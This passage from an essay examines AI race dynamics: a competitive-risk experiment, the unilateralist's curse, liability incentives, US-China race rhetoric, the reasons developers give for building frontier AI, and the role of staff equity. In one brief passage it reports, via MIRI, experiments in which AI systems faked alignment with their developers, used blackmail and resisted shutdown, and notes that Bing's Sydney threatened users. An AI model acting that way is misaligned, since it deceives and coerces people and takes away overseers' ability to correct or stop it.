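Choosing Unsafe risked a "setback", which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

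In a six-round race with the ceiling at 60%, one player chooses Unsafe three times and the other always chooses Safe. The first player advances (3 × 1.5) + (3 × 1) = 7.5 steps against the other's 6 and wins. The winner's chance of a setback is 3/6 × 60% = 30%. The winner has earned 110.2 points including the prize, but the risk of a setback lowers the expected score to about 77. If the winner had always chosen Safe too, the players would have tied and the winner would have kept 56 points for certain.

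This player can win by half a step with just one Unsafe move instead of three. Doing so carries only a 10% risk and earns about 97 points on average. Either player can gain by pulling ahead alone in this way, but if both choose Unsafe in all six rounds, they tie, each faces a 60% risk, and each can expect only about 25 points.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often with a 90% ceiling than with a 60% one. They also predicted that people's general taste for risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked, would be related to how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction came true. Leaving out the first round, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time under both ceilings, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict how they would race.

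The researchers added the group with the 10% ceiling after seeing the first results. Those players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the others in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for other factors such as nationality. The groups also took part months apart, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Something other than the ceiling may have caused the difference.

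With both predictions refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. This analysis was exploratory, so some of the patterns could be due to chance. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was in an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607 in the most detailed regression). If such a player would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, they would do so about 65% of the time.

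The effect was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had planned. The coefficient was 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times higher, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.057). The planned regression allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, which could explain the difference. Without that allowance, two reckless players who happen to meet will look as if they are copying each other.

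The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (P = 0.048), but this effect was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first move of the game (P = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead. A simpler regression that averaged over all situations showed no clear effect of position.

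Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Unsafe earned more points in every round, and some people would probably have chosen it even without a rival. A group playing alone for the same points and with the same setback risk would have shown how much difference a rival made.

The setback also fell only on a player who took the risk and then won or tied. With a 90% ceiling, this made losing attractive. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that the only stable one at that ceiling was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind, so they never win the prize or risk a setback.

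Holding back would not protect developers in the race Hubinger fears, because the losers would die along with the winners and everyone else. That might make developers more willing to take risks, or less willing, since billions of other people would also die. We can't tell which from the experiment, because one player's setback could not reduce anyone else's earnings. The results do suggest that people who could lose their own money gave more attention to their rival than to the size of the risk, although they may not have thought very hard about either for a prize of £2.

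### When one actor is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that, unlike a race, can arise when nobody is trying to win and everyone involved wants only what is best for all. In its example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all of them.

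When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the one who judges it most favourably decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not, and their restraint made no difference once Austin's rabbits began to breed.

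The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that *N* actors decide independently and each has a probability *p* of going ahead. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten actors decide independently and each has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from errors of judgement. Each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and a typical error (one standard deviation) is 1. A single actor will mistake it for a good idea about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. The average of the ten estimates would probably be close to the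 true value, but a single estimate above zero is enough for the project to go ahead.

Developers' estimates of a danger vary more when the danger is hard to judge. The danger from AI is hard to judge, since researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys gave very different probabilities of human extinction. Even if most developers think a project is too dangerous, this spread makes it more likely that at least one developer will think it is safe.

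A difference in motive can have the same effect as a difference in judgement. In the experiments with magic tricks, curious people estimated the risk of a shock about as accurately as others but were more willing to accept it. The chance that someone runs a dangerous experiment can depend more on the boldest scientist's curiosity than on the average scientist's. If nine laboratories each have a 5% chance of running it, and a tenth has a 50% chance because its director is so eager to see the result, the probability that at least one runs it is 68%. Without the tenth laboratory, it would be 37%.

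The 65% figure depends heavily on the ten actors judging the risk independently. If they all relied on the same safety test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance that anyone went ahead would be only 10%. AI developers are somewhere in between, because they read the same papers and hire each other's staff. The lower chance is hardly reassuring, though, because a shared mistake would lead all ten to go ahead at once.

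Actors also influence one another's decisions. In a race, one company's decision to go ahead can affect what happens to the others and may push more cautious companies to follow. Other people's restraint can instead encourage caution. Someone who finds that nine equally well-informed colleagues have declined to run an experiment has good reason to suspect that their own estimate of its value is too high.

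Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors correct for the unilateralist's curse even if they cannot consult each other. In one of their examples, an actor who alone could carry out a project should go ahead whenever they estimate its value to be positive. If two actors could do it, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, each should wait for at least 1, which is the size of a typical error. They also warn that a majority vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. A vote among the heads of frontier AI companies would probably be skewed in this way, since someone who thought that nobody should build such systems would be unlikely to found a company to do it.

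The curse also works in reverse when a single actor can block something. If every company had to agree before any of them slowed down, the least worried company could keep them all going.

It is less clear that the curse does harm overall. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many important advances came from people who ignored the majority. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. A forum post called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that independent action may have done good in the past because institutions such as the Church suppressed it so strongly. Science now rewards being first, so they think the curse may be more dangerous today than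 ever.

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the race model, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often keep the problem under control. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch harmful drugs. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme dangers, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He wrote that future AI, unlike the AI of 2016, would fit all three descriptions.

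The unilateralist's curse may apply less directly to AI companies than to the rabbit case. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, but many developers would deny this because they think their own company would be more careful than others. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which also weakens the effect. If each actor independently has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 65% with ten actors but 27% with three. However, a company that declines this year can change its mind next year, and more companies may be able to act as the technology becomes cheaper.

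### When safety pays

In both the race model and the experiment, precautions slow a player down, and their only benefit is a lower chance of a disaster or a setback. Real companies have other reasons to be careful. Customers may avoid a product that deletes their files, courts may award damages, and a serious accident can ruin a company's reputation. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their race leaves out regulation and reputation, and suggest testing liability in future experiments.

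The race model can show how much such incentives might matter. Suppose that customers value safety enough to make up for half of the delay it causes. A team's score is then *c* − *s*/2. Doubling every score does not change who wins, so this race is equivalent to one with a score of 2*c* − *s*, which doubles *µ*. For five teams with maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

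Liability can be even more effective. In the original model, a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Suppose the team that causes it gets −1, because it has to pay damages or its staff feel deep guilt. For the same five teams, with *µ* at 2, winning is now worth *s* − (1 − *s*) on average, and each bit of extra risk lowers that average twice as much. The equilibrium condition becomes (2*s* − 1)/2 = 2/5, so *s* rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and the chance of disaster falls to 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a race does not have to end in recklessness if a disaster is worse for the team that causes it than for the others.

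The threat of lawsuits and lost sales encourages caution only about disasters that courts and customers would survive. Nobody could sue a company for causing human extinction, and its directors would know that beforehand. Commercial incentives can still reduce the risk of extinction where the same precaution also prevents smaller accidents. A well-sealed sandbox, for example, stops an agent from breaking into another company today and might help contain a more dangerous agent later. Research on aligning a superintelligence that does not exist yet offers customers much less, so a company under pressure could cut it without losing sales.

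### Talking a race into existence

A company in a race acts on what it believes about its rivals, and those beliefs can be wrong. At Los Alamos, Joseph Rotblat and many of his colleagues worked to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, but Germany was never close to building one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of an AI race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between countries more likely. They asked whether people could describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation instead.

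The strategies in the experiment show how a false alarm can start a race. Two players who both begin with Safe and then copy each other's last move will choose Safe for the whole game. But if one hears a rumour that the other is about to choose Unsafe, and chooses Unsafe first, the other copies this in the next round. The first player has by then gone back to Safe, and copies the Unsafe move in the round after that. They alternate until the game ends, each choosing Unsafe about half the time, although neither wanted to start a race.

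The best-known example of race talk is the claim that the United States must beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used this claim. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money because China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said it was an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

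China's published plans do not fit well with the idea that it is racing to build AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The latest Five-Year Plan says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one large project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The government could also change its plans before publishing new ones, so these documents do not show that China would stay out of a race.

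Transformer is not a neutral source on this. Its article draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and he calls the idea of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The evidence that this is already happening is mostly anecdotal. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the White House's new AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Cooperation is still possible despite such talk, since the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Axios.

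OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete for customers, staff and investment even if there were no race with China. Talk of that race may intensify their competition, and it gives them an argument against rules that would slow them all down equally. Nobody knows how much slower they would go without such talk.

In the race model, letting teams see each other's precautions can calm a race that rests on a misunderstanding. If two teams have no enmity, so that each is perfectly happy for the other to win, and *µ* is 0.5, both choose complete safety when each knows that the other is careful. But if one team wrongly believes that the other has cut its safety to 0.5, its best response is to cut its own to about 0.67, because it would rather win with a fairly safe AI than lose to a dangerous one. If the other team sees this, it will drop to about 0.83. Once the first team sees that its rival is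 actually at 0.83, it can return to complete safety, and then so can the rival. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities.

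## The reasons developers give

Rivalry can explain why a company hurries, but few developers would cite it alone to defend dangerous work. Developers say instead that the benefits outweigh the danger, that nobody can make such systems safe without building them, that someone else would build them anyway, or that it is better for careful people to build them first. Each of these is an argument as well as a motive, so it can be sound even if the person giving it has other reasons for carrying on.

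### Benefits worth the risk

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He has a personal reason to want these benefits soon, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

One objection is that no cure is worth a 10% chance of extinction. Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance depends on developers' choices, not on a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Developers can train a model carefully or carelessly, and can hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small". The benefits would then only have to outweigh the danger that remains after careful work.

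One of his employees, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, disagrees. Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. In a post explaining the move, he wrote that the technology has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that its benefits do not currently justify building superintelligence. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. A defender of the work could reply that people with incurable diseases have not consented to a delay either.

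Much of this disagreement is about timing. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the eight billion alive. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, but it would save more lives than that on average if it cut the chance of extinction by over 0.75 percentage points. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could "greatly reduce the risk" that something goes seriously wrong. If he is right, the benefits are a reason to build AI eventually but not to build it as fast as possible. Since September 2026, he has called for slower progress.

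The calculation assumes that everybody waits. If only one company waits, its rivals may still produce both the cures and the danger, so the case for continuing depends heavily on what those rivals would do.

### Learning by building

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people who are worried about AI would train some of the most capable models in the world. It argues that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how well methods work as models grow. It adds that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, experiments on small ones probably won't convince anyone. Anthropic concedes that this is a difficult trade-off, because such research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

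The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and Nate Soares heads, argues in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* that racing ahead is unnecessary. It thinks researchers already have far more to study than they understand, enough to occupy them for decades. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users, and nobody knows exactly why. In experiments, AI systems have pretended to share their developers' aims, resorted to blackmail and resisted being shut down. MIRI tells any executive who built AI only to study it that they "can stop pushing."

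MIRI also considers the current approach a dead end for alignment, because developers grow these systems without understanding what goes on inside them. If MIRI is right, studying each new model might never lead to a safe superintelligence.

One reply is that existing models may lack the faults that matter most. Amodei applies this argument to the models of 2023. He says a pause that year would have made little sense, because studying those models to learn about later ones was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He and MIRI still disagree about whether anyone should have built them, but now that they exist, the need for something to study is a weak reason to hurry with the next one.

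Some failures may also leave nobody able to learn from them. Carlsmith points out that researchers can't use trial and error on the failures that matter most for safety. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that, in the worst case, AI might look safe until very powerful systems existed. Tests on weaker models would then be falsely reassuring, much as the shuttle's safe returns were at NASA. Carlsmith's best hope is that developers get lucky, or that AI systems short of superintelligence do the missing research for them very quickly. He describes this plan as nowhere near good enough.

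The argument justifies building a model to study, but it doesn't establish when to stop. At every level of capability, a developer can say that the important problems will only appear at the next one. The argument would be more convincing if developers named in advance what they needed to understand about one model before training its successor.

### Someone else will build it

Sam Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He also proposed that a nonprofit own the technology and that the staff earn "startup-like compensation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

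Altman's reasoning is a form of the replaceability argument, which rests on the sensible principle that people should judge a choice by the difference it makes. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would otherwise have taken the job, the first has saved far fewer than 100 extra lives. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose replacement would have done identical work has added nothing to the danger.

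80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, promoted this argument in its early years but later gave it less weight. One reason is that a skilled job may stay empty when a good candidate turns it down. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that many firms do not have a fixed number of posts and hire every qualified person they can find. If frontier AI companies hire like this, a researcher who turns down a job leaves the company with one fewer researcher, and its work goes slightly more slowly.

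80,000 Hours says it is also a misuse of the argument to ignore a job's direct harm because someone else would do it. The philosopher William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, considers a similar objection to taking a high-paying but morally controversial job to give to charity. Many people think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On that view, a locksmith should not open a stranger's door for a burglar, even if there is another locksmith across the street. A critic writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre doubts that donations could make up for the harm anyway, and says everyone who worked in turning mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they ever earned.

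The argument that someone else will build superintelligence anyway is stronger for a company than for an engineer, because a company that closes does not stop its rivals. Carlsmith thinks this possibility is the only viable justification for trying to build it. But he also sees a clear solution in principle, which is for everyone to hold off under an enforced agreement.

In *Why are we doing AI?*, Wilson says she has for years asked transhumanists, effective altruists and other enthusiasts why people are building something that could end life. She complains that their answers treat AI's arrival as inevitable, which makes it seem pointless to ask whether anyone should build it. Each developer may be right that the others will carry on, but AI may be inevitable only because they all reason this way. One developer can't change that by leaving. However, anyone who sincerely gives this reason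 ought to welcome a rule that binds every developer, since it would remove the only thing forcing them to continue.

If an equally good engineer would fill the post, as the replaceability argument assumes, staying does no harm but also no good. An engineer who says they make AI safer by staying therefore has to claim to be better than the likely replacement.

### Careful people should get there first

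Amodei argues that Anthropic can make the risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist, partly by setting an example that others have to follow. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

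Other versions of the argument put more weight on being first. Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, explains that many people who fear AI expect that the first system able to improve itself will pull rapidly ahead and could then stop anyone from building a rival. If that is true, whoever builds that system decides what happens to everybody, and someone who thinks they can build an aligned one has a reason to work day and night. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a more modest reason, quoted in Willison (2026). He thinks the best case for quickly training smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example to protect infrastructure. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

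Nearly every founder can use this argument, which weakens it. In a 2016 email reported by Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and worried that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI, which its founders saw as a careful alternative to Google. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI. Both companies compete with OpenAI.

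The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks this a bad bargain. Amodei partly agrees about Anthropic's effect on its rivals, writing that leading the field gives it more influence over other companies but "also accelerates the field". But he argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or some of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

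Some invented numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% without the careful company. If the company enters, it wins half the time, and the risk when it wins is 8%. When it loses, the risk is still 10%. The average is then:

(0.5 × 8%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 9%

The careful company's entry lowers the risk by one percentage point. But a new competitor may also make everyone race faster, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If the faster race adds more than one point to the risk, no matter who wins, the careful company has made the world more dangerous, even though it is safer than its rivals.

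The margin depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Average risk before any extra racing | Extra racing risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9% | 1 point |
| The company wins only a quarter of the time | 9.5% | 0.5 points |
| The risk when it wins is 5% instead of 8% | 7.5% | 2.5 points |
| Rivals copy its precautions, so their risk falls to 9% | 8.5% | 1.5 points |

The last row is Amodei's Race to the Top. It helps, but in this example it would not be enough if the company's entry added two points.

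Nobody can measure the first two risks by counting past catastrophes, because there have been none, so people rely on opinion. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and calls these numbers "a way of stating my subjective beliefs". The company's chance of winning is also a guess, though test scores show who is currently ahead. The extra risk from racing may be the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how fast the other companies would have gone if the careful one had never existed, and on how much their extra speed matters.

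In the example, the answer depends on a single percentage point, while AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction differ by tens of points. Carlsmith says he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic than with it, but he does not claim to have calculated the answer. He says he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

He also thinks it can be right to do safety work at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall, provided that the individual's own contribution makes things better. The distinction between the company and the person is reasonable, but it lets almost anyone who works on safety use the argument, whatever their employer does.

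### When a reason is a rationalisation

People rationalise when they adopt a justification because it permits what they already wanted to do. They may sincerely believe it, and it may even be true. They reveal the rationalisation when they carry on once the reason no longer applies, as many scientists at Los Alamos did after Germany surrendered.

MIRI applies this test to AI companies and infers that executives who kept building AI after researchers had plenty to study were never doing it just for the sake of alignment. This inference holds only for executives who gave alignment research as their sole reason. Amodei also cites AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first, so he can consistently continue after researchers have enough to study.

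Amodei says that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks it can be built safely, or why he would notice if he were wrong. The promise would be easier to check if Amodei said what evidence would change his mind. He has, however, changed his position on slowing down, which is some evidence that he does not simply defend whatever Anthropic is doing. It is not strong evidence, because he wants his competitors to slow down too and says that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

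Bandura's theory of moral disengagement gives a more detailed account of how people excuse themselves. He described eight mechanisms, and several of them resemble things that people in AI have said:

| Mechanism | What the person does | A similar statement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the conduct as serving a worthy cause | Amodei: not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" |
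| Euphemistic labelling | Describes it in mild words | OpenAI's term "iterative deployment", which Down To Earth compares to edging towards a cliff to see what the jump looks like |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares it with something worse | Musk in 2016: a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" |
| Displacement of responsibility | Puts the choice down to an authority or to circumstances | Altman in 2015: people can "almost definitely not" stop AI |
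| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the responsibility among many people | An AI company employee, according to Wilson: how users treat an AI will determine whether it is morally viable |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignores or plays down the harm | Amodei: the right choices can make the risks "very small" |
| Dehumanisation | Treats the victims as less than human | No similar statement among those quoted here |
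| Attribution of blame | Says the victims brought it on themselves | No similar statement among those quoted here |

These resemblances prove very little. A surgeon also justifies cutting someone open by the good it will do, and anyone choosing between two bad options must compare them. Bandura was describing people who act against their own moral standards, but Amodei and Carlsmith say they are acting on theirs. Calling their reasons moral disengagement therefore assumes that they are wrong about this. People who disengage also usually play down the harm, which is a poor description of the more alarmed developers. Evan Hubinger, for example, has told the public that AI could kill everyone.

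Cognitive dissonance, a theory that the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, may fit them better. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behaviour, and they try to reduce it. In one experiment, Festinger and a colleague had students do very dull tasks and then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while students paid only $1 had to persuade themselves that they had not really lied. Later dissonance experiments have had mixed results.

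People who build AI while thinking it could kill everyone could resolve that conflict by leaving or by deciding that the danger is small. Developers who still give high estimates of the danger have done neither, but they could also resolve it by coming to believe that their own presence makes things safer. That belief is flattering, almost impossible to disprove, and compatible with their high estimates, but developers who really were making things safer would believe it too.

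Carlsmith expected something like this before he joined Anthropic, writing that the company might be an echo chamber and that a salary and shares could distort his views. He had already published his main opinions about AI, so readers can compare them with what he says later. He says that if he concludes that joining was a mistake, he aspires to admit it and leave. Others think that safety researchers tend to underestimate this danger. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, one commenter claimed that ties to the company had led researchers, including the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways".

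A proper test would need many people. Researchers could ask candidates with job offers from AI companies how much each company adds to or reduces the danger, and ask again two years later. If those who accepted had become much more favourable to the company that made the offer than those who declined, dissonance would be a plausible explanation, though inside knowledge might have the same effect.

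Even clear evidence of a developer's motive would not refute the developer's argument. An engineer whose shares are worth a fortune can still be right that a rival is more careless. People can check Kuhn's claim about hiring regardless of who makes it. Motives matter more when an argument rests on a judgement that outsiders cannot check, such as Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely.

They matter most for the claim that careful people should get there first, because that claim depends on how those people will behave under pressure. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complains that Anthropic's 2023 document never discusses the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, all of whom would gain from going faster. This is a fair objection to the argument itself, because if commercial pressure would make the careful company as reckless as its rivals, the 8% in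 the example above should be 10% and the company's entry does no good.

### Doubts about the fear itself

All of this assumes that developers are afraid of what they are building. Some sceptics think the fear is mistaken, and others suspect that people exaggerate it because they benefit from raising alarm.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. He says that technology companies have long cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and that extinction fits this myth because only a work of genius could be so dangerous. Journalists then treat the people building AI as the best authorities on what it will do. Ball writes that the myth has been so successful that the people who created it now seem to believe it.

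Cal Newport, a computer scientist, says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that the companies are many technical breakthroughs away from one. A reader replied that early in 2026 the best models scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, and that they have since improved enormously. That is a reason to doubt Newport's confidence about the pace of progress, although success on a reasoning test is a long way from superintelligence.

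Newport's sources connected to the companies have nevertheless persuaded him that the companies are sincerely committed to superintelligence. He thinks this commitment explains much of their irresponsible behaviour, including the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. If he is right, the belief makes developers more dangerous whether or not it is true.

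Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, is more suspicious of the motives behind warnings about AI. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he lists what people can gain from alarm. A company can push for rules that burden its competitors or present its own product as the safe one. It can also attract investors, who may assume that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world is valuable. Individuals get attention and praise. Ng says he has seen people begin with mild warnings and become more extreme as others rewarded them, and he thinks some then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. This suggests that a researcher's public estimate of the danger could be too high for psychological reasons, just as dissonance could make their opinion of their employer too generous.

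Ng warns that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

Goedecke points to the age of the fear as evidence that it is sincere. By 2008, Yudkowsky was publishing papers on how AI could destroy humanity, when there was no product to advertise and the idea sounded like science fiction. The fear therefore can't have been invented in 2026 to sell shares. Its age is weaker evidence that company staff are sincere, because Goedecke uses "AI researcher" loosely for anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone, and people can have other reasons for repeating the fear now.

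The emails from 2015 and 2016 are useful because Altman and Musk wrote them in private, and they became public only years later, during a court case. They show that, before he had a company to promote, Altman was thinking about whether anyone could stop AI. But he was also trying to interest Musk, a rich man, in a project, and Musk's message expresses concern about Hassabis gaining too much power rather than about extinction.

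The timing of the recent warnings makes them look more self-interested, because an executive who warns that AI is advancing dangerously fast is also telling investors about its rapid progress. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a stock-market listing when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that xAI had raised $20 billion.

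Marketing is a much less convincing explanation for some of the other statements. Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or helping to cause it, and Hubinger wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A company presenting itself as the safe choice would be unlikely to want its staff to say either. Jacob Coxon insisted when he resigned that "This is not a marketing stunt", according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. His word alone would not prove it, but he did give up his job. Ng could point out that Coxon was rewarded with attention, as his post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. But Coxon is unlikely to have counted on an audience of that size when he decided to leave.

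## Pay, colleagues and the cost of leaving

An engineer who finds none of these arguments convincing still has a job to lose. Leaving a frontier AI company can mean giving up a fortune, a prestigious position and the daily company of friends, whether or not the case for the work is sound. Some of the colleagues Joseph Rotblat left behind at Los Alamos also feared for their careers, but none of them held equity in the project.

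### What staff stand to lose

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Employees earn these awards gradually by staying, which is called vesting. Someone who resigns normally keeps what has vested and loses the rest. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years.

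Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 showed how much money is involved. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, people holding its options had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested. That leaves about $46 billion unvested. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* also reports 1.03 billion stock units (promises of shares) whose holders had not yet served long enough to receive the shares. At the offer price of $83, these units were worth about $85 billion.

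Together these come to an average of roughly $25 million that each of the company's 5,300 employees would have forfeited by resigning that autumn. The figure is crude. It mixes two share prices, and the company has not said how unevenly the awards are spread, so most employees may have had far less at stake.

Salaries are high too. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* puts base pay for staff software engineers, a senior grade, at $350,000 to $850,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that share awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

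Employees have also seen that waiting pays. Before the listing, they could sell shares only when Anthropic arranged it. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 the company offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of people with at least two years' service, with a limit of $2 million each. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that it arranged another sale in April 2026 at about $26 a share. Seven months later, the offer price was more than three times that.

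The financial pressure to stay varies between employees. A recent recruit may have almost nothing vested, while many early employees have enough money to stop working. If somebody with tens of millions of dollars already vested keeps doing work they think might kill everyone, unvested shares are probably not the main reason. Researchers could test how much vesting matters by comparing the number of people who resign in the month before their first shares vest with the number who resign in the month after.

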